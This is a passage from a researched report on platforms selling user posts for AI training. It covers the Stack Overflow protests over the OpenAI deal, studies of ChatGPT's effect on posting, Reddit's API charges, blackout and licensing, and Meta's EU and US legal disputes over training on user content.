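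Several other users overwrote their posts in protest because the site stops users from deleting some posts, including answers that the asker has accepted. One replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message. In a comment quoted by ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, the user said that moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. Some protesters filled their posts with gibberish, and others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI.

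Penalties varied. yagmoth555, a moderator on Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, said its moderators had suspended "a lot" of users in a week. Staff had told them to suspend first-time offenders for 30 days without warning, because restoring so many posts took a long time. yagmoth555 thought deleting answers was pointless because the Internet Archive already had copies, and directed suspended users to the company's form for legal and European data-protection requests.

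Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. That is the only public estimate, and there is no count of the posts they changed. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, found a spike in moderators reversing edits around the time of the deal but did not use it to estimate the number of protest edits.

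Comparing the protest with the 100 million understates its size, because most of those people only read the site. About 927,000 people posted at least once in the year before ChatGPT, and only about 20,000 of them were regular contributors who mainly answered questions. If 300 people took part in the protest, they were 0.03% of those who had posted, or 1.5% of the regular answerers if they all came from that group. Disapproval was much wider than the protest. The announcement's score reached −1,065, and each account has one vote, so at least 1,065 people voted against it. Only users with some standing on the site can downvote.

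The protest could hardly have damaged the archive. If 300 people had each overwritten 100 answers, they would have altered about 0.05% of the 59 million posts, and moderators were restoring them as they went. A lasting effect would have to come from people who stopped contributing without vandalising anything, and Chandrasekar's estimate doesn't count them.

### The case for restoring the answers

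The company relied on its terms of use, under which contributors license their posts to it permanently and irrevocably. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reported that moderators also said an answer is part of a collective work, so its author can remove it only in exceptional cases. Other people may have corrected the answer, voted on it or linked to it, and if the author deletes it, the next programmer with the same problem can't use it. Several contributors who disliked the deal accepted this argument. One noted that the site had for years suspended people for mass deletion, whatever their reason.

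This is a strong argument for restoring the text but a weaker one for the deal, because a contributor can agree that answers should stay available to everyone and still object to the company selling access to an AI developer. The company defended the sale by saying that such partnerships bring in revenue it can spend on the community.

Attribution was the protesters' most specific complaint. A system that looks up an answer and shows it to the user can name the author and link to the post. When a model is trained on millions of answers, there is usually no way to tell which of them shaped a given sentence. The company promised attribution without saying which of these uses it meant. In its press release, it also referred to crediting the Stack Overflow community, whereas the licence requires credit for individual authors.

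Credit affects the supply of answers because volunteers work partly for it. In Gans's model, credit is part of u, the personal reward for answering. Contributors who would happily let a company use their credited answers may see little point in writing answers that become anonymous training data.

Contributors also objected that they had no way to opt out. In a reply to the announcement, one argued that they had agreed only to uses a reasonable person could have expected at the time of posting, and that these did not include training language models. The reply included the line "I feel violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited" and had a net score of about 460. The argument is stronger as a complaint about fairness than as a legal claim, because broad licences exist partly to cover uses that nobody has yet thought of.

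Many protesters also accused the company of hypocrisy, because its site had banned AI-written answers and it was now working with the maker of ChatGPT. Keeping unreliable text off a site is consistent with selling reliable text to an AI developer. But the company had tried to weaken enforcement of the ban a year earlier, so contributors had reason to doubt that it still cared about keeping AI text out. The ban was extremely popular, and its announcement had the highest score ever recorded on the policy forum, 5,249, according to Scholtz and colleagues.

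The same researchers sorted reactions to four of the company's announcements about AI and found that 98% of those about attribution and 99% of those about payment were negative. They read closely only 81 of the 328 posts, all by users with high reputation scores. People who reply to an announcement are also more likely to be angry than those who ignore it, so the percentages describe active critics rather than contributors in general.

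### Posting had halved before the deal

Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT was released. The figures below count questions and answers together and come from two versions of a study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs.

| Time | Posts per week | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 110,000 | |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | About 60,000 | Six years of gradual decline |
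| Mid-2023 | About 40,000 | Six months of ChatGPT; the strike was starting |
| May 2024 | About 30,000 | The OpenAI deal |

Weekly posts fell by roughly 7,000 to 8,000 a year on average from 2016 to 2022, then by about 20,000 in six months. To estimate how much of this was due to ChatGPT, the researchers used difference-in-differences with four comparison sites. They chose the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They also chose two mathematics forums, Mathematics and MathOverflow, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

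The first version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), put the average fall over those six months at 16% relative to the comparison sites. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), put it at 15%. In both versions, the effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

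The average comes from a regression of the logarithm of weekly posts, with a coefficient of −0.163 (1 − e^−0.163 ≈ 15%). Its standard error is 0.058, so the data are compatible with an average fall of about 5% to 24%. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway, and any posts that the comparison sites lost to it would make Stack Overflow's loss look smaller.

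Stack Overflow was the only site in the comparison with full exposure to ChatGPT, so the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that happened only there in those months. For example, the company made new users wait 30 minutes between their first posts instead of three, to slow the posting of AI-written answers. That rule is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because it should have affected newcomers most, but posts by first-time users fell by only about 8%, compared with 22% among people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts and 15% among those with more than 100.

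Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), estimated the effect differently, by comparing activity with an expected level that allowed for seasonal patterns. They found a similar fall, of about 20% within 15 weeks, but in their data it was concentrated among newer users. Nobody has resolved this disagreement, which matters for the future supply of answers because newcomers eventually replace the experienced people who leave.

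Burtch and colleagues found no such decline in Reddit's programming communities. They argue that people go to Reddit partly for the company of other programmers, which ChatGPT can't replace, while Stack Overflow discourages small talk and exists to provide answers. But the two sites also attract different questions. Stack Overflow closes questions that ask for opinions or career advice, and these are the ones people may want other people to answer even if an AI can. The comparison therefore can't show whether social ties or the type of question protected Reddit.

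### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which AI models have the most training data. This fits the explanation that people were leaving because ChatGPT could answer their questions well. Anger at the company would not obviously affect Python more than a rare language.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 54,600 questions, 30 a day over five years, and used an AI model to sort them into three levels of difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years afterwards, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, so the result doesn't depend only on the AI model's labels. The loss of easier questions was concentrated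 in common topics, where AI models had plenty of earlier answers to learn from.

A rising share of advanced questions doesn't mean that people asked more of them. If advanced questions go from 15% to 54% of the total while the total falls by 72%, their number stays about the same. If the total falls further, the site receives fewer advanced questions than before.

Stack Overflow received 30,000 posts a week in May 2024, the latest month in the published series. If about 42% of those posts were questions, as was the case between late 2021 and late 2023, users asked roughly 55,000 questions that month, compared with an average of about 75,000 a month over those two years.

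Easy questions in common languages are also the least useful for training new models, because the archive already covers them well. But the decline was not limited to weak or repetitive posts. The proportion of posts with negative scores hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, and experienced users also posted less.

### The people who wrote the answers

Most of the evidence for substitution concerns people who ask questions, but the deal mainly affected people who answer them. Askers post to get help, whereas answerers, who had written the answers OpenAI wanted, give their time for recognition or goodwill. A loss of trust should therefore show up more clearly in answers, edits and votes than in the number of questions.

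Regular answerers were cutting back well before the licensing deals. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT's release. Those who had mainly answered questions wrote significantly fewer answers over the next year, to November 2023. Stack Overflow reported on the policy forum that frequent answerers had been leaving at four times the previous rate since ChatGPT's release.

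Substitution can also cause this decline indirectly. When fewer people ask questions, answerers have fewer questions to answer and fewer readers to impress. The 2023 dispute over AI-written posts may also have pushed some of them away, and the year Kim and colleagues studied includes the whole strike. The deals with Google and OpenAI can't have contributed, because the company had not yet announced them.

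### How to isolate the effect of the deal

None of these studies measures the OpenAI deal's effect on contributions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues end their causal analysis in May 2023. They explain that AI models later improved at mathematics and better ones reached Russia and China, so the comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. Han and colleagues have data up to 2025 but test for a change only at ChatGPT's release. Scholtz and colleagues say their evidence can't support a causal conclusion.

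A simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the deal's effect, because OpenAI launched a much better free model, GPT-4o, a week after announcing the deal. Researchers also cannot copy the Unsplash study, in which only some photographers had pictures in the released dataset, because Stack Overflow sold access to everyone's posts, which leaves no comparison group.

Researchers could instead compare answerers by how much of their past work the deal covered. For example, two people might have been answering equally often on the same topics in early 2024, one with 2,000 old answers in the archive and the other with 50. Better AI tools should affect both similarly, but the deal put far more of the first person's work to a new use. If the first person cut back more after 6 May 2024, that would suggest a reaction to the deal. Researchers would need to measure answers relative to the number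 of suitable questions, since both people would have fewer to choose from, and check that long-serving contributors were not already leaving faster.

Activity on another site would provide a second check, as Instagram did for photographers. Many answerers also contribute to software projects on GitHub under their own names. Those who stopped answering questions in May 2024 but stayed just as active on GitHub are more likely to have turned against Stack Overflow than to have lost interest in helping other programmers.

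Even a clear effect from the deal could be small compared with the losses to AI tools. If 1,000 regular answerers had each been writing two answers a week and all had left over the deal, the site would have lost 2,000 of its 30,000 weekly posts, or about 7%. That would still be a serious loss for anyone who wanted expert judgement, because regular answerers take on the hard questions and correct other people's mistakes.

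### AI-written answers

The number of posts can also understate the fall in human contributions, because some of the remaining answers may come from ChatGPT.

Liu looked for signs of this in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. To check that this was not ordinary drift in how people write, Liu drew 1,000 lists of other words that had been equally common. The largest rise for any list was about 7%.

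The increase varied greatly between sites. Liu divided the sites into three groups by how often people revised answers within 30 days of posting before ChatGPT existed. Use of the words rose by about 29% relative to the matched lists in the group with the least editing, but did not rise in the group with the most. People made most of these edits to their own answers, so the difference may reflect how much care people on each site take over their answers rather than how well others police them. Liu could not observe who used AI, and people may also pick up its vocabulary from reading its output.

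Kim and colleagues found a similar change on Stack Overflow. After ChatGPT's release, people who had mainly asked questions began to post more answers, and their answers became more similar to the ones ChatGPT gave to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of these people's answers than before, but a larger share of the answers from regular answerers. Readers could apparently still tell better answers from worse ones, at least on average.

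Developers rely on that ability when they use votes and accepted answers to train reward models, as Wang and colleagues did. An AI-written answer does no harm to such data if knowledgeable people read it and vote it down, and it may even provide a useful example of a plausible mistake. Wrong answers damage the data when they arrive faster than people can check them, as they did in December 2022, or when the people who would have checked them have gone. Both were true for a time during the 2023 strike, since the moderators who stopped work were the ones who removed bad posts.

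In the discussion of the OpenAI deal, one contributor planned to post only answers generated by OpenAI's own models, so that the company would end up training on its own output. There is no evidence that many people did this, but it would be harder to stop than the protest edits. Moderators could restore an overwritten answer from the site's records within an hour, whereas a fluent, wrong answer has no earlier version to restore, and someone has to know the subject well enough to notice the error.

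## Reddit: paid access to users' posts, the 2023 blackout and continued growth

In 2024 Reddit, like Stack Overflow, sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts. Reddit's 2023 blackout had been a much larger protest than Stack Overflow's, yet its audience grew from 73 million daily users in late 2023 to 130 million in the third quarter of 2026. This growth counts against the argument that selling contributions drives contributors away.

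### Charging for the programming interface

For years, outside programmers could read and write Reddit posts for free through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Volunteers built moderation tools on it, developers built phone apps, and AI companies used it to collect training text. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of the API. According to Fortune (2023), its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit's conversations were extremely valuable for the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and he saw no need to give that value to the largest companies for free.

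*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who used third-party phone apps for Reddit, reports that Reddit set the price of access at $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, who made the app Apollo, estimated his bill at $20 million a year. Apollo had about 900,000 daily users, so the bill came to about $22 per daily user, twice the $11 that Reddit earned per daily user in 2023. Apollo and several other apps closed at the end of June 2023.

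Reddit gave AI companies as the reason for the charges, but the people immediately harmed were users of third-party apps. Reddit also stood to gain if those users moved to its official app, because the third-party apps did not show its advertisements. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that the users who moved were worth an extra $16–18 million a year in advertising. The protest that followed was mainly about apps and moderation tools, so it is only indirect evidence of how people feel about AI companies training on their posts.

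### The blackout

On 12 June 2023, the volunteer moderators who run Reddit's communities began closing them to the public. Counts of the closed communities range from 7,000 to nearly 9,000, out of more than 100,000 active ones. Huffman said the protest would change nothing because "we made a business decision that we're not negotiating on", as Fortune (2023) reported. Four days into the protest, more than 4,000 communities were still closed, some with tens of millions of subscribers.

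Reddit warned moderators that it could replace those who kept their communities closed. Some moderators reopened their communities with rules meant to make them useless. In r/videos, every title had to contain profanity, and r/pics filled with pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Both had dropped these protests by August, according to Slashdot's *Are the Reddit Protests Over?* In July, Reddit took over r/malefashionadvice, where there had been a push to move the community to Discord and Substack.

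Reddit's moderators could do far more damage than the people who defaced their answers on Stack Overflow, because one moderator can close a community of millions by changing one setting. But Reddit decides who moderates, so it could reverse a closure as easily as Stack Overflow's staff could restore an answer.

Some users also deleted their accounts or ran scripts that overwrote years of their own comments. As on Stack Overflow, outside archives already held copies.

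### How many people left

Waltenberger and colleagues collected the 5.4 million comments made across Reddit between January and November 2023 by 9,125 people who had posted in the communities for six of the apps. They compared the four months before the protest and shutdown with the four months after.

| Average per day | February–May | August–November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users who commented | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
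| Comments by app users | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Commenters who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Commenters in ten large communities | 127,200 | 126,725 | No significant change |

The researchers conclude that 22% of the app users left permanently. That is probably too high, because the figure also counts ordinary turnover and people who stayed but commented on fewer days. Before the shutdown, on a typical day, about six people in the sample made their last comment. At that rate, about 1,100 people, or 12% of the sample, would have left in the six months between the midpoints of the two periods.

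The timing gives clearer evidence that the shutdown itself drove people away. On 30 June, 331 people made their last comment, and another 4% of the sample stopped in the next two weeks. Together they make up about 8% of the sample, excluding those who left during the June protests.

The study found no fall in activity across Reddit, which makes a mass exodus very unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that the six apps had a combined audience of 1.8 million people, roughly twice Apollo's. If 22% of them had left, Reddit would have lost about 400,000 of its 73 million daily users, or 0.5%. Activity in the ten large communities varies so much from day to day that the comparison could miss a fall of 2%. Four of the ten are about sports, whose seasons overlapped differently with the two periods compared.

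### What the posts sell for

In early 2024, before going public, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over up to three years. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year. Press reports put OpenAI's May 2024 deal at about $70 million. If that is also an annual figure, the two deals bring in about $32 million a quarter.

Reddit reports its income from data licensing as part of "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising. Other revenue was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Reddit, 2025) and $48 million a year later. Advertising brought in $847 million in that later quarter (Rijo, 2026), so licensing accounted for at most about 5% of revenue.

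Users receive none of the money. If Reddit shared the $48 million a quarter equally, each daily user would get about $1.50 a year. To pay anyone enough to change their behaviour, Reddit would have to limit payments to a small group, such as moderators or people who answer specialist questions.

Users can't opt out of licensing except by not posting in public. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to handling social media data in AI research, quotes Reddit's terms for outside developers, which forbid them to train AI models "without the express permission of rightsholders in the applicable User Content". Users are normally the rightsholders, but the licence they grant Reddit lets it sublicense their posts without asking them.

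Reddit defends licensing by arguing that contracts let it require buyers to protect users. It has said, for instance, that licensees must remove posts that users delete. This helps someone who wants an embarrassing post to stop appearing in search results or chatbot answers, but it does not undo the training of a model that has already learned from the post.

### Lawsuits over who may sell the posts

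In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, alleging that it had kept scraping the site (copying posts with automated software) after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. That October Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three data-collection firms, alleging that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's search results.

Reddit relied on its user agreement and unfair-competition law, among other claims, in its case against Anthropic. In its case against Perplexity and the others, it used a law that prohibits bypassing technical protections. Neither case rests on copyright in the posts. In the United States, only a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, and Reddit holds a non-exclusive licence to text that its users own.

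Reddit can charge for users' posts because it controls access to the site. If it wins in court, AI companies will have to pay Reddit, and if it loses, they may be able to take public posts without paying anyone. The people who wrote the posts are not parties to the litigation and gain no income either way. Reddit also faces antitrust counterclaims over its deal with Google.

### Closing the free routes in 2026

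Because Reddit sells access to its data, it has a reason to close free alternatives. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would end RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in a separate reader without logging in, on 13 November. It would also stop taking new requests for API access on 31 October and close public API access in March 2027. After that, programs will have to run on Reddit's own developer platform or under a commercial agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*).

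Reddit blamed scraping and automated abuse for its plan to remove RSS feeds. Open RSS, a feed service, acknowledged in *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* that some feed-reading programs misbehave. In *Reddit to Remove RSS*, Tsai (2026) quotes Jeff Johnson, a software developer, who asked why Reddit didn't simply tighten its existing limits on feeds. Johnson planned to leave Reddit on 13 November and close the community where he supported his product's users.

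These closures also contradict earlier assurances. In 2023 Huffman said the API would stay free for moderation tools and academic research. In August 2026 a Reddit administrator wrote that the company would "continue to support limited public API access", but by the end of September Reddit had set an end date for that access. In the hold-up model, such reversals raise q, the probability that contributors assign to an unwelcome change. Moderators are especially exposed to such changes because they have spent years building tools that work only on Reddit.

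The moderators' announcement drew 751 comments in four days. According to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026), one moderator wrote that RSS was the only way they found out about new posts in some communities. Reddit offered moderators an app that sends alerts to Discord, but told everyone else that "there is no replacement". It is also paying $1,000 for each eligible program that moves to its platform. The $1 million fund would cover 1,000 programs, and more than 14,000 have registered.

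Some moderators objected more to a change in Automod, a tool that applies rules they write. New communities, and those that have never used Automod, will no longer be able to use it to remove, filter or approve posts. Reddit has replaced parts of it with AI enforcement, which critics expected to lead to more bans.

On 29 October Reddit said it would become a mainly logged-in site, starting with tests outside the United States. Logged-out visitors will still see the homepage and any pages they reach through search engines or shared links (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Huffman said the change would improve the service, help target advertising and protect against scraping. People already had to log in to comment or vote, so the change won't directly stop anyone from contributing, but it may reduce the number of casual readers who later become contributors.

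### Whether contributions fell

Reddit's headline count of daily users includes people who only read. It rose by 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but had stopped growing by the end of that period. Reddit warned that the count could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" in the fourth quarter if the number of people arriving from search engines kept falling. A fall of 11% would return it to 116 million, its level in the third quarter of 2025.

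Figures on posting are scarcer. According to its 2024 listing documents, Reddit had roughly 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it had more than 27 billion. People and programs therefore added about 10 billion in under three years, compared with 17 billion in the previous 18 years. Contributions can't have collapsed after the blackout or the licensing deals, although an average over nearly three years could hide a recent decline.

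Reddit currently seems to be losing readers because people use AI answers instead of visiting the site. Reddit's CEO, Huffman, blames Google's AI answers and says its conversational AI Mode "does not drive traffic" (Southern, 2026, *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Google is also Reddit's customer.

Independent evidence is more mixed. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Google leaves Reddit's adult communities out of these summaries but still lists them in ordinary results, so the researchers could use them as a comparison group. They tracked 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and found that AI Overviews raised daily comments in non-adult communities by 12.0% and the number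 of commenters by 12.4%.

The gain was more than twice as large in communities built on opinions and personal experience as in those built on facts. A summary can answer a factual question completely, but someone who wants to know what a divorce or a city is like may click through to read the whole discussion. The extra gain for experience-based communities largely disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

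Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of new posts. AI Overviews seem to have brought in people who joined existing discussions rather than starting new ones. The study can't show whether the licensing deals discouraged anyone from contributing, because Reddit sold posts from both groups of communities.

### Why most contributors stayed

Burtch and colleagues credit social ties with protecting Reddit's programming communities from ChatGPT. Such ties are also one possible reason for Reddit's continued growth, and the larger gains in experience-based communities are consistent with this. But social ties better explain why users resisted AI tools than why they tolerated the sale of their data, since close communities can also leave together, as a few did in 2023.

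There is better evidence that Reddit's users lacked an equal alternative. Lemmy, a volunteer-run site with a similar format, grew from about 1,400 active users to 69,000 between June and July 2023, then fell to around 32,000 before growing again. At its July peak it had about a thousandth of Reddit's daily audience. For most app users, changing apps was much easier than changing sites. Even among those who had publicly threatened to leave, the number commenting each day fell by less than half.

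Many contributors may also not have noticed that Reddit was selling access to their posts. The licensing deals changed nothing users could see on the site, and people learned of them mainly from the news. The blackout was hard to miss because moderators had locked people out of communities they used. If awareness of the deals was low, Reddit's growth is weak evidence of how contributors would react to a clear notice and a real choice.

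### What the headcounts leave out

A growing site can still lose its best contributors. There is little sign that the most active app users left, since those who still commented on a given day averaged 5.7 comments, up from 5.3. But the number of comments doesn't measure expertise. About 5,000 people moved away from one community in 2023, and its former moderators told 9to5Mac that many of the most prolific posters were among them.

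User counts don't show all of the losses. The volunteers who run r/IAmA, where well-known people answer questions from the public, stopped recruiting guests after the API changes. Reddit also removed moderators of r/AccidentalRenaissance, a community for photographs that resemble Renaissance paintings. One of them said the old team had included people with training in art history. Replacing them keeps the number of moderators the same but loses the judgement they used to decide which pictures belonged. A developer who treats votes and removals as human feedback would get noisier data from such a community without seeing any fall in volume.

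AI-written posts could also keep the totals up. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a debating community. Members learned of this only after the researchers told the moderators. Reddit's count of 27 billion does not separate human posts from automated ones, so the human share of recent growth is unknown.

Reddit's restrictions on data access will make these questions harder to answer. The studies by Waltenberger et al. and Zhang et al. both used Arctic Shift, a volunteer's archive that draws on the public API. From March 2027, anyone who wants to collect such data, including researchers trying to measure whether the restrictions drove contributors away, will need Reddit's agreement.

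## Meta's AI-training terms and the legal limits on changing terms afterwards

Reddit sold access to its users' posts without letting them refuse. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, could not do the same in Europe, where data-protection law gives people rights over information about themselves that a platform's licence can't remove. Meta had to tell users that it planned to train AI models on their public posts and let them object. Regulators delayed the plan for eleven months before allowing it.

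In October 2026 Meta proposed commercial terms that would have let it collect and use material from the websites of businesses with accounts on its platforms. This time Meta shelved the plan within weeks, after publishers, regulators and courts intervened. The two disputes involved laws that protect different people.

### The European plan: announced, paused and restarted

In May 2024 Meta began notifying European users of a new privacy policy that would take effect on 26 June. It planned to train its AI models on adults' public posts, photographs and captions, some of them many years old, but not on private messages between friends. Anyone who objected had to fill in a form explaining how the use affected them.

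noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, filed complaints in 11 countries on 6 June, arguing that Meta needed people's consent. On 14 June Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that Meta had paused the plan. The Irish regulator leads the EU's supervision of Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. Meta paused in the UK as well, and restarted there in September 2024 with a simpler form.

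In April 2025 Meta announced that it would begin training in the EU on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments as well as what they typed to its chatbot, Meta AI. It promised to honour the objections it had received in 2024. The Irish regulator did not block the training. It said that Meta had made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and asked the company to report back on how well the safeguards worked.

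A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. Hamburg's data-protection authority had opened an urgent procedure and then dropped it. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application because it saw no urgency. Both rulings concerned only emergency orders, so neither finally settled whether the training was lawful.

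### Purpose limitation and legitimate interest

Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, regulators consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which the person gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect that person, and what safeguards the company has added.

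If someone posted a holiday photograph publicly on Facebook in 2012 to show it to other people, that purpose has little to do with training an image model, which counts against Meta. In Meta's favour, the picture was already public, and one photograph among billions is unlikely to change how the model treats the person in it. A post about an illness would be a harder case, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

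A company also needs a legal basis for each use. Consent is one. Meta relied on another, legitimate interest, which has a three-step test:

1. The company must have a real and lawful interest, such as building an AI product.
2. It must need the data for that interest, meaning that it could not reasonably get the same result by less intrusive means.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. What those people could reasonably have expected counts here.

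The Cologne court accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interest. It gave weight to Meta's use of only public material, its removal of some identifying details, and users' ability to object or make their posts private. Opponents of the plan pointed to a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which found that Meta's interest in personalised advertising did not justify using people's data without their consent. They argued that its interest in training a general-purpose AI model on years of posts should not justify this either. But an advertising system builds a profile of each person and acts on it, whereas a model mostly uses posts as examples of how people write or what things look like.

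Those safeguards reduce the harm to individuals, but they do less to address the complaint that people didn't expect their posts to be used this way. A notice in 2025 can change what people expect to happen to their posts in 2026, but someone who posted a photograph in 2012 had no such notice. The legitimate-interest test treats people's expectations as one factor among several, so a use that nobody foresaw can still pass.

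### Objection and erasure once a model is trained

Under the GDPR, people can object, for reasons relating to their own situation, when a company uses their data on the basis of legitimate interest. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The right to object is unconditional only for direct marketing, so Meta's promise to honour every objection went somewhat further than the law required.

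The form covered only a person's own posts, so Meta could still use a public picture of that person posted by a friend who hadn't objected. Someone who objected before 27 May 2025 could keep their posts out of the training altogether, but a later objection affected only later training.

The right to erasure has a similar limit. A person can have a post deleted from Facebook and removed from the data for the next model, but the law may not reach a model already trained on the post. That depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator. In its view, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data by examining or querying it. Regulators have to decide this case by case.

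If a model can reproduce somebody's home address, it fails that test and the person may have a claim. Most posts leave no recoverable trace, so the people who wrote them have no right to make the developer retrain. The Board also concluded that regulators could order a company that had trained a model unlawfully to delete the unlawful data, the whole data set or, if lesser measures would not be enough, the model itself. Deleting a model would not always work against Meta, because it has released several models for anyone to download, and those copies would remain in use.

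### The American rule: keep the promise you made

*Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Meta can already train AI models on ordinary users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and the main federal limit on retroactive changes to terms is the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices.

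FTC staff applied that law to AI in February 2024. They described a conflict of interest at AI companies, which want more training data but have promised to protect their users' privacy. Changing the promise would be an easy way to resolve the conflict, but the staff warned that doing so through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" may be unfair or deceptive. It may be deceptive because people provided their data relying on a statement that is no longer true, and unfair because people who have already given their data can't avoid the harm.

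The cases behind the warning are old and mostly small. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' information. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out the data, and could not apply later policy changes to data it had already collected without customers' consent. The settlement in the 2023 case against a genetic testing company included a $75,000 payment and the destruction of DNA samples kept for more than 180 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024).

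Meta has faced a larger case of this kind. In 2009 Facebook made public some information, such as friend lists, that users might have set to private. The FTC alleged that it had neither warned users nor asked for their approval. Under the 2012 settlement, Facebook had to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings.

All these companies had broken a promise. The rule is hard to use against most platforms that sell or train on public posts, because they promised little about how posts would be used, even if the new use surprises contributors. Reddit, for example, never told its users that it would keep their posts away from AI developers, and the licence in its terms was broad enough to cover a sale.

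### Orders to delete models

The FTC has also made companies delete what they built with wrongly used data. The clearest example for AI is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. It told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. It also used faces from their photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

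In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data from children under 13 who had used its diet app without proper parental consent. In 2023 it imposed a similar requirement on Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over face recognition in its shops.

This remedy is a much stronger deterrent than a small fine, because the company loses the product as well as the data. But the FTC obtained these orders through settlements, so courts have hardly tested its power to demand them from a company that contests them. The models in these cases were also fairly small and built for one purpose. A general-purpose model may draw on thousands of sources, and destroying it because one source was tainted would cost far more than the training data was worth. A regulator might well accept removing the data from the next model instead, which is roughly what Meta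 already offers Europeans who object.

The FTC is unlikely to bring such a case against a major AI developer in 2026. The law has not changed, and the 2024 warning is still on the agency's website, but a staff post has no legal force of its own. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove burdens on AI. That order concerned fake product reviews, so cancelling it did not retract the FTC's view of retroactive changes. But the cancellation signaled that the FTC is more reluctant to restrict AI companies, and platforms have probably noticed.

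### The commercial terms of October 2026

Meta's second dispute began over terms for businesses that were due to take effect on 30 October 2026. Under these terms, any business using Meta's products would have authorised Meta to collect content from websites associated with that business. Kubicki (2026) explains in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* that this included companies that had never bought an advertisement and only managed a Facebook page or an Instagram account. Nearly every news organisation has such a page or account.

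Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes Commercial Terms Language Experts Said Allowed Scraping of News Sites* (2026) reproduces the clause, which let Meta use web crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) and create "test credentials" to reach content. Meta could then use anything it found to "develop", "improve" or "train" its products, among other purposes. Businesses could opt out only by ceasing to use Meta's products commercially.

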